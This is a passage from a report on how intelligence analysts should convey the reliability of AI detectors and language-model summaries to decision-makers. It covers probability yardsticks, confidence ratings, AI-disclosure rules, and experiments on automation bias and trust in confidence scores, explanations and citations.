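Even slow change makes a list less accurate over time. Suppose every entry on a list of 1,000 military buildings is right on the day analysts approve it, and 1% of the buildings change use each year. The share still right after t years is 0.99^t, which is about 90.4% after ten years, so roughly 96 entries are wrong. The 1% is invented, and finding the true rate would require rechecking old entries.

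Reviews after strikes are one source of such information. Cohen reports that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within about a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. People preparing other targets therefore lacked an analysis that might have shown them which entries to distrust. Crow's letter also says that Central Command's staff for reducing civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time post. That programme was partly meant to track where schools and similar buildings are.

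Giving each entry an expiry date would be a simple improvement. The software could block any entry that nobody had compared with recent imagery in, say, the past year, unless a named officer overrode the block and gave a reason. Commanders in a hurry would still override it, but they would have to do so one building at a time. With 1,000 targets in a day, that may be the only way to keep them from ignoring the age of the data.

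### Evidence that vetting shuts out

Public sources held much of the evidence that the Minab building was a school. Just Security describes years of online presence and open satellite imagery that showed the building's civilian use, and Stewart and Ali found archived copies of the school's website. A model confined to approved military data would have had none of this evidence. Vetting lets fewer false statements reach a model, but it also removes true ones, especially from new informants, local websites and private photographs. These sources are the least likely to have a grade, and they are often the first to show that something has changed.

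In the launcher case, suppose the agency lets the language model read only reports graded C3 or better. Thirty of the forty pass. One of the ten left out is an F6 report from a first-time informant, who says that the army has begun covering timber lorries to look like launchers. The summary of the other thirty will be more consistent, but it will omit the best reason to doubt the detector. It would be better to have the model summarise the approved reports and the others separately. The analyst could then see where the two summaries contradict each other and send someone to find out why.

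The output can also be wrong when the source is good and the model is approved. The informant who wrote "03/06" may deserve an A, and the language model may have passed every accreditation test, but the model can still misread the date. The grade applies to the informant's report and the accreditation to the model's average performance on test material, so neither shows how the model handled this report. An analyst therefore has to read the original report to check any sentence that a minister will act on.

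## Putting model uncertainty into an intelligence product

Once the all-source analyst has checked the reports, the desk may have a dozen figures about the launcher detector, such as its hit rate, its false alarm rate, the intervals around both and the score of 0.92. The minister will read one paragraph, so the analyst has to work out which figures affect the judgement and explain how in words that a reader without technical training can use.

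### From many figures to one rating

In a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Hughes and colleagues propose doing this in stages. They call it dimensionality reduction, a statistical term for describing something with fewer numbers.

1. Analysts receive technical figures, such as error rates or precision and recall at several alert thresholds, along with sourcing information, such as the origin of the training data.
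2. They simplify these into two qualities, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. They combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating for the model's outputs.
4. The rating helps them choose the term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that goes with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

The minister sees only what comes out of the fourth stage.

About 99% of the launcher detector's answers are right, but only 15% of its alerts in this region are. The minister is asking about an alert, so the analyst should use the 15% figure and give its range of 6% to 35%, which comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Using the 99% figure would also comply with the scheme, but the rating would be badly wrong.

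Historic consistency presumably means how steady the model's past performance has been. A detector whose alerts are always right about 15% of the time is easier to use than one whose rate varies between 5% and 60%, because analysts can allow for a steady error. Suppose a year of checks found steady results in deserts, but nobody kept records for woodland. The detector's consistency at the wooded site is then unknown. Hughes and colleagues leave the analyst to combine the two qualities, and here the statistical confidence has to be low.

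That rating does not determine the likelihood. To estimate it, the analyst can start with the 15%, which gives odds of 0.18. An imagery analyst then judged the vehicle to be a launcher. Suppose that in past checks of the detector's alerts, imagery analysts accepted 80% of the real launchers and 10% of the false alarms. This judgement then multiplies the odds by 8.

| Share of alerts that are right | Odds after the alert | Odds after the analyst's check | Probability | Yardstick term |
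|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 33% | Unlikely |
| 15% | 0.18 | 1.44 | 59% | Likely |
| 35% | 0.53 | 4.24 | 81% | Highly likely |

The middle row supports "likely". The other two rows justify a low analytical confidence rating, because the tests cannot rule out false alarm rates that would change the term to "unlikely" or "highly likely".

If the detector's alert gave no information, the estimate should return to the share of vehicles at such sites that are launchers, which may be one in ten. An analyst who distrusts the detector may be tempted to pick a term near 50%, which would be much too high if the share is one in ten.

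### A poor sentence and a better one

Writing "The AI is 92% confident that there is a missile launcher at the site" is the quickest way to report the result, but also the worst.

A minister will read this as a 92% chance, which nothing in the test record supports. The sentence also omits the date, which matters because the launcher is mobile. It attributes the finding to the software and doesn't mention the analyst who checked the image. Nor does it say that another report of a launcher came from the same detection, or what evidence might overturn the claim.

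A better version might read:

> It is likely (55% to 75%) that a mobile missile launcher was at the site on 3 June. Analytical confidence is low. The judgement rests on one satellite image, in which software flagged a vehicle and an imagery analyst identified it as a launcher. Most of the software's alerts in this region are false, and nobody has tested it on camouflaged vehicles or decoys. Another agency's report of a launcher repeats this detection and adds no evidence. A radar image consistent with a launch tube would strengthen the judgement, and evidence that the army is disguising timber lorries would weaken it.

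This takes about 100 words and omits both the 0.92 and the detector's hit rate. The hit rate would matter more if the minister had asked whether the region was clear of launchers. The sentence about false alerts is needed because a reader who knows that software flagged the vehicle will otherwise probably assume the software is usually right.

If space allows only two sentences, the analyst can shorten the paragraph to: "A mobile missile launcher was likely at the site on 3 June. Confidence is low because the judgement rests on one image and on software that nobody has tested against decoys."

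### What Directive 203 requires

US analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Like the British rules, it grew out of failures. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the law behind it incorporated findings from the commissions on the 9/11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction.

For each major judgement, a product should give the likelihood of the event and the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. It should also note the causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or the age of the information, and explain how they affect the analysis. Where appropriate, it should identify indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. Analysts who express likelihood must use one of two sets of terms.

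| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

The American and British scales differ, so a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. NATO's 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures uses five terms, and its "likely" runs from 60% to 90%. A paper shared between allies should therefore give the percentages as well as the words.

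#### Separate sentences for likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 forbids combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that a launcher was likely at the site" breaks this rule. A reader could take the sentence to mean that a launcher was probably there but the evidence is thin, or that a launcher probably wasn't there.

A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions showed confusion when assessments put likelihood and confidence in one sentence. It also found differences in how analysts were supposed to set confidence levels. Source quality always came first, but in some approaches analysts also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. In the launcher case, where decoys are possible, these differences could lead one office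 to write "moderate" and another "low" on the same evidence.

Splitting the sentence solves only part of the problem, since readers must still know that the two ratings measure different things. Even so, the rule is worth following because it takes no extra work and helps keep out phrases such as "92% confidence".

#### Information or judgement?

The directive requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements. Neural networks make this harder because a label such as "missile launcher" beside a box on a screen is a program's conclusion about the image, but it looks like information from a sensor. The underlying information is that a long vehicle stood under trees beside a road. A product that reports "imagery shows a missile launcher" presents a judgement as fact.

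Products should also assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is significant or an improbable event would have a large impact. For the launcher, the alternatives include a timber lorry and a decoy.

Another standard requires products to explain how a judgement compares with earlier ones on the same topic. Suppose the desk moves from "unlikely" to "likely" because the supplier has retrained the detector. If the desk doesn't give that reason in the paper, the minister may wrongly conclude that the neighbouring state has started moving missiles.

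Directive 203 does not mention AI, but ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can meet the standards in Directives 203 and 206.

### Words against numbers

Analysts have long known that readers disagree about what probability words mean. In 1951 a US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials behind it, later wrote that he had meant odds of about 65–35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

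The argument over using numbers is nearly as old. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. One answer is that forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while intelligence analysts often get no such feedback.

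Readers don't necessarily interpret probability terms as fixed scales such as the Yardstick define them. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 online participants, who read statements containing Directive 203's terms. Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, they matched 66% of the time. Putting the ranges in a table behind a link, or in a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the term, did not substantially improve agreement.

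The result probably applies to ministers too, since they have less time than these volunteers to look up a table. It is a strong reason to write "likely (55% to 75%)" in the text itself.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found another problem with using words alone. In 2018 they rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world events to categories like those in official scales, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate. In the launcher case, "likely" covers both 56% and 74%, a difference that might well affect whether the minister orders another satellite pass.

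The British objection is that exact figures look more precise than the evidence allows. Experiments published in 2017 by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser suggest that the danger to readers is smaller than people feared. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

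The objection has more force for AI outputs. A number from a computer looks more like a measurement than an analyst's estimate does, and the model gives 0.92 to two digits whether or not anyone has checked it. The best compromise is to print the range that defines the analyst's chosen term and leave the model's score out of the sentence. Even then, a reader could mistake "55% to 75%", which only defines the word "likely", for a confidence interval. The test data for the launcher are consistent with a probability anywhere from 33% to 81%, and the confidence rating and its explanation have to convey that wider uncertainty.

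### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has begun to send out some products that no person has worked on. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that a standard template around each of these products carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency when it adopted the label, said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know that a product is machine-generated so they can assess it and perhaps ask more questions.

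The label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine performed, for example whether it extracted the information from the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in the matrix for each product. NGA did not release a picture of the template or the full wording.

Whitworth's description covers how the agency made the product but not how often such products are right. Two machine-generated reports could carry the same label with the same matrix even if one came from a detector whose alerts are right 95% of the time and the other from the launcher detector, whose alerts are right 15% of the time. Readers who distrust machines would discount the first report too heavily, and readers who like them would trust the second too much. The label would be far more useful with a line such as "About 15 in 100 alerts of this kind in this region are correct."

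A label for work that no human has touched also leaves out much of what matters. It would no longer apply once an imagery analyst had looked at the box on the wooded site for five seconds, even though nearly all of the product's content came from the detector. Nor would the label automatically carry over when other people rewrite the content for the minister.

### When must a product disclose the use of AI?

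Hughes and colleagues argue against a rule that intelligence products mention every use of AI. Agencies now use AI in so many steps that such a rule would put a notice on nearly every page. If a model only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could overload the reader. One interviewee worried that details about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. Participants generally agreed that most final products need to state only that AI was used, since the analyst has already evaluated the AI's error rates.

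The study called for guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment on where to set the threshold, and for standard terms to describe the limits of AI. The British government's text on uncertainty, published 11 months later, has no rule for a neural network's score or error rate.

US rules go further. Directive 505 sets its threshold at data that AI "produced or substantially influenced", but doesn't define "substantially". It suggests a watermark as one way to notify recipients. A bill before the US Congress, S. 4615, would set a lower threshold for intelligence that might inform lethal targeting.

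| | What triggers disclosure | What the reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues' proposal | AI matters enough to the judgement, with guidance to define how much | Usually only that AI was used |
| Directive 505 | AI produced or substantially influenced the data | That AI was involved |
| S. 4615, section 706 | Any use of AI in developing intelligence that could inform lethal targeting | The model, its task and a person to contact |

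Section 706 would also require the label to stay attached and visible to everyone who later handles the data on an intelligence system, so that it would not disappear when someone rewrites the page. The label would not have to include an error rate, but the contact would be able to answer questions about the system's performance. For other intelligence, section 703 orders a study of whether agencies should identify information that AI generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that marking.

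The Senate committee's labelling rules will bind agencies only if the final law keeps them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended in August that the bill pass. The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July, and that bill would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has a division for intelligence. Meanwhile, the White House has been pressing for speed. A presidential memo in June directed the FBI and ODNI to build closer relationships with the leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies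 to move faster on AI* (2026).

A practical threshold for disclosing an AI output is whether the likelihood term or the confidence rating would change if the output turned out to be wrong. The detector's alert meets this threshold because the whole judgement started with it, but the translation of one minor intercept does not. The machine summary of the forty reports is a harder case. An analyst who has read only the summary couldn't tell if the model had left out the one report about disguised lorries, and so can't know whether an error in the summary would change the judgement. The safe course is to disclose the summary unless someone has read the reports.

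Disclosure also matters when no analyst has made an error. If three desks send the minister papers that rely on the same detector, the minister may mistake them for independent confirmation. Naming the detector in each one lets the minister's staff notice that the papers share a source.

### What one rating hides

A single statistical confidence rating makes different kinds of weakness look alike. For example, an analyst might rate two detectors "moderate", both used at sites where the chance of a launcher is 20% before anyone looks at the image. Detector A finds 50% of launchers and raises false alarms at 0.1% of empty sites. Detector B finds 95% of launchers and raises false alarms at 5% of empty sites.

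| | Chance of a launcher after an alert | Chance of a launcher after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 11% |
| Detector B | 83% | 1% |

An alert from A is nearly conclusive, but the absence of one means little. For B, the absence of an alert is stronger evidence than an alert. A minister deciding whether to protest about a launcher would therefore prefer A, while a commander who wants to send a convoy past the site would prefer B. No single rating of the model can serve both, because the rating ought to depend on the claim the output is used to support.

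The right response to a low rating also depends on its cause. If nobody has tested the detector in woodland, the agency can order a test. If it did badly in woodland tests, the agency should give the alert less weight and look for other evidence.

The case for a single rating is that decision-makers have little time and expect to take confidence ratings at face value. One of Hughes and colleagues' interviewees said a report has failed if its reader needs any skill to use it or has to interpret it. British assessments already reduce many doubts about human sources to a likelihood term and a confidence rating, and it would be strange to give a minister more detail about software than about an informant.

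Both sides can have most of what they want if analysts rate their confidence in the claim rather than in the model, and always state the main reason for the rating. "Low, because nobody has tested the detector in woodland" is only a few words longer than "low", and it gives the minister something to act on.

### Detail on request

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach for everything that does not fit in the paragraph. The main assessment should always make sense to a reader with no technical background. Anyone who asks should be able to get more information on the system's performance and limits, perhaps in a technical annex. Before high-stakes meetings, officials should be able to get a short briefing from an expert in the government's network of scientific advisers.

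For the launcher, the first layer is the paragraph above. The second could be half a page with the detector's version, its hit rate and false alarm rate with their intervals, the 6% to 35% range for the share of alerts that are correct, and a diagram tracing both reports of a launcher to one image. The third would be the model card and the full test record. MeriTalk reports that NGA has already created a standard model card and accredited two AI models, one of them from its own Maven program.

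The objection is that busy readers rarely ask for more detail. In the Turing Institute's exercise with senior officials, only a minority requested more technical detail, even though the exercise was about AI. Wintle's experiment also supports this objection, because a table one click away did little to improve readers' understanding. The answer may not help some readers who do ask. Hughes and colleagues recall evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs.

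Proposed US legislation could reduce the detail in the top layer for the busiest readers. Section 603 of S. 4615 would turn most of Directive 203's standards into law. It would omit the rule on separate sentences, though ODNI could keep that rule as policy. The bill would also require all-source products to include a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, but it would exempt products of fewer than 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief.

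The objection is valid and limits what an agency can safely move to an annex. A caveat should stay in the main text if knowing it might change the decision. The false alerts, the shared source and the lack of tests on decoys all meet that condition. The width of the interval around the hit rate does not, so it can go in the annex, where a specialist will look for it.

Before a decision to use force, an agency could also require a scientific adviser to read the test record and report anything the paragraph has left out, so that the minister is not the only person responsible for asking. Hughes and colleagues would make their briefings optional, and they expect that officials may stop needing them as they grow more comfortable with AI. But officials can get used to a detector without it becoming more accurate, so it would be better to drop the briefings when the detector's record in current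 conditions justifies it.

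## How operators and decision-makers respond

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Even if an agency measures a detector's error rates well, traces every source and words its caveats carefully, its analysts may still believe the detector when it labels a timber lorry a launcher. Researchers have tested how people respond to most of these aids, but usually with members of the public and rarely with intelligence staff.

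### Measuring reliance

In the most informative experiments, participants give their own answer, see the system's advice and then give a final answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who watch for cyberattacks on drones, uses two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched.
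- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Suppose an imagery analyst labels 100 vehicles "launcher" or "not a launcher" before seeing the detector's labels. The two agree on 70 vehicles, and 65 of those shared labels are right. In the 30 disagreements, the detector is right 20 times and the analyst 10 times. If the analyst switches in 12 of the 20 cases where the detector is right (60%) and stands firm in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong (80%), 85 of the final labels are right. Perfectly appropriate reliance, which means choosing the right label in every disagreement, would give 95.

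Suppose a more attractive display makes the analyst trust the detector more. The analyst now switches to the detector's answer in 16 of the 20 disagreements where it is right, but keeps their own correct answer in only 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. The total is still 85 correct decisions. A survey would show higher trust and the software's log would show more agreement, but the decisions would be no better. If the opponent then sets out decoys, so that the detector is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, an analyst with the new habits gets 16 of them right, compared with 22 under the old habits.

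### Sixteen senior officials

Decision-makers are harder to recruit than students, and Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence on them. They first held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. In January 2024 they ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from several British departments and agencies. The officials received assessments about election security, supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier's output, and discussed what to do.

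The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. In the launcher case, they would presumably accept more readily that a launcher was at the site than that the neighbouring state had moved it there in response to an ally's exercise. They saw AI's findings as a good reason to investigate further, but not as enough on their own for high-stakes action. They also examined these findings much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence.

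All of the officials were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could interpret. The request is sensible, but bad evidence can easily satisfy it. Report 17, for example, looks like the kind of human source they wanted, but it only repeats the detector's alert.

Participants' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who had it led the discussion. One who didn't said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". A minister in that position may defer to whichever colleague sounds most comfortable with the subject.

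The exercise was small and used a single scenario. Its AI outputs were fictitious, so there were no right answers against which to judge whether the officials' caution was appropriate or excessive. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know they are being observed, and an official in front of colleagues has good reason to look careful. The researchers expected demands for assurance to fall as AI became more familiar, so officials may already be less cautious nearly three years later.

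### Automation bias at West Point

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst makes an error of commission by reporting a lorry as a launcher because the software drew a box around it, and an error of omission by never looking at an image tile because the software raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

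Their own experiment is the closest test so far of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After giving a first answer, the cadets received advice from either an AI or a human analyst in most rounds, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

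In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so it could not have caused this mistake there. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

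Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, yet they count 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The "rejections" therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

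Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as untested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public responded almost equally to the two descriptions. At least some military readers therefore act on a statement about testing, which is encouraging for anyone who writes a model card. The statement did not help the cadets in this experiment because tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong. In the field, it would help only if the system had been tested in conditions similar to those in which it is used.

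Both groups answered before they saw any advice. Analysts using an imagery system usually see the detector's labelled box with the image, so they have no earlier answer to defend, and automation bias may well be stronger. An agency could follow the experiment's order by hiding the box until the analyst has made a judgement. Doing this for every tile in a 10,000-tile machine search would defeat the purpose of the search, but it is practical for the few images on which an assessment depends.

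### Displayed confidence scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three answers, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between three groups.

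| Average score shown | Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's advice | Participants who noticed that the scores were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

People followed more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when the scores were too low. An average error of ten points in either direction removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. The three groups rated their trust in the AI similarly, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem. The launcher detector's score has a much larger error, at 0.92 in a region where only 15% of its alerts are right.

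In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 participants whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. When the AI was overconfident, they followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their final results were not significantly better. An agency that knows its detector's scores are too high should therefore correct or remove them rather than rely on a warning. Whether a calibrated score is better than no score remains open, since every group saw scores.

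#### What people think the percentage means

A much larger study suggests that labels have little effect on what people believe. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with high-confidence indicators averaged 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators averaged 3.62. Participants also rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones, at 3.78 and 3.63.

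Interviews with eight chatbot users help explain why. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several moved between meanings during one conversation. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it. An operator who reads 0.92 that way will check the output less, even though the system did no checking to produce the score.

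Participants trusted percentages less than the words "high" and "low" before they learned whether the answer was right. However, *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, British guidance for government analysts from the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit, cites emerging research in which readers trusted numbers more than words. The guidance is about analysis by people, which may explain the difference.

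### When a language model expresses doubt

Expressing doubt in the answer itself can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
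| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With a sample that small, chance could explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "believe", but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

A model's expressions of doubt are risky because a small change in wording can lead a reader to accept an answer they would otherwise have checked. If an agency has measured how often its model is right when it uses each expression, it could have software replace the model's wording with a standard term. Without such measurements, it would be safer to instruct the model to omit these expressions and let the analyst express any doubt.

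Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject correct answers more often.

The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit says the latest research suggests that analysts can admit their doubts without losing the reader's trust, but it warns that some decision-makers lose confidence in an analysis when the uncertainty is large. It recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining what each means for the decision. It also advises stating both the chance that something is true and the chance that it is not, because readers easily overlook whichever is left out. For the launcher, an analyst would write "about 15 in 100 alerts are right and 85 are false".

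### Citations and explanations

Many readers treat a citation as evidence without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded by DARPA, 303 online participants put their own questions to a chatbot, whose answers came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address.

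Some of the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with real ones. When they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citation (7.55 out of 10 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). These detailed results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that even random citations raised trust.

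Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as trust. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns below combine the results to show how often participants would have been right with a model that was right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way with both.

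| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy, model 50% right | Final accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree less with wrong answers and slightly more with right ones, though the slight increase could be chance. The best display depends on the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time, an explanation helps because agreeing is usually correct. With one that is right only 15% of the time, people would be right 38% of the time with sources alone and 26% with explanations alone.

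Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with most of the wrong answers in every version, whereas only 18% of the public switched to wrong advice about aircraft. The rate was higher partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Their participants also did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the model's.

Most of the benefit of sources probably came from the minority of participants who clicked on them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered links. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who choose to click may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, whereas the models that Onweller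 and colleagues tested often gave citations that didn't support the claim. Readers who didn't click on such citations would be reassured by sources that might not back the claim.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Agreement was lower for these explanations (70%) than for the consistent ones (83%), so the contradictions were a useful warning. For the forty reports about the wooded site, software that placed conflicting statements side by side might therefore help an analyst more than a smoother summary would.

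#### Saliency maps and other displays

A saliency map is the usual way to explain a decision about an image. It colours the pixels that most affected the score. If the colour falls on the road and not on the vehicle, the analyst has a good reason to distrust the alert. The map is much less useful when the detector relies on the right pixels but misidentifies the object. If the detector misclassified a timber lorry as a launcher, the map would probably highlight the long load, just as it would highlight a real launcher's tube. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced many of a network's weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map.

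Several earlier experiments cited by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI when it was wrong. One likely reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality and don't study it. They are especially likely to accept a saliency map this way, because a highlighted vehicle looks convincing at a glance.

Adding detail about uncertainty can also reduce performance. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), an Australian defence review, describes a target identification task in which people performed worse when text about confidence was added to a symbol showing the degree of uncertainty. The review also found that showing uncertainty improved decisions on relatively easy tasks but not on harder ones, and that the displays users preferred were not necessarily the ones that helped them. An agency that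 chooses a display based on analysts' preferences may therefore choose one that doesn't improve their decisions.

Newer studies of explanations often report trust, which is hard to interpret on its own. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compared three forms of support from models that base their outputs on named features, such as "tube on top" for a launcher, and found no significant difference in overall trust. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people trusted a system less when it asked them questions than when it gave a plain written explanation. The lower trust could be a good sign, since questions may make people think harder, but confirming this would require counting right and wrong decisions.

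### Which aids improve decisions?

| Aid | Effect on decisions | Effect on trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links to accurate sources | People accepted fewer wrong answers, with no loss on right ones | Higher |
| Written explanations | People accepted more answers, right and wrong | Higher |
| Scores that are too high | People followed more wrong advice | No clear change |
| Scores that are too low | People rejected more right advice | No clear change |
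| Warnings about overconfident scores, with feedback | People followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice | Lower |
| High-confidence and low-confidence indicators | Not measured | Slight change in perceived accuracy |

Links to sources have the best record, but they depend on the reader having time to open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened a source took 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. An extra minute per alert would add about two hours for the 118 alerts in the launcher example, and an imagery desk could probably find that time. An extra minute per target would add nearly 17 hours for the roughly 1,000 targets of the Iran campaign's first day. Under that pressure people will skip the links, which will then affect only how much they trust the output.

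There is less direct evidence on time pressure than its importance warrants. The West Point experiment allowed either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, but the harder rounds also hid more of the picture, so we can't separate the effect of less time from that of less information. In the studies that Chung and Wark reviewed, uncertainty significantly slowed inexperienced users but did not slow experienced ones. This suggests that a display tested on unhurried volunteers may work better or worse for a tired watch officer.

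### Training and track record

Some people in and around the US Air Force think practice matters more than the display. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to operators' trust in the drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes defences against drones, said at a conference in September that trust was crucial when crews had only seconds to stop a drone attack (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

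These are opinions, and they mostly treat trust or comfort as the goal. Crews who are comfortable with a faulty system are more dangerous than nervous crews, so an exercise should include system failures that the crew has to notice.

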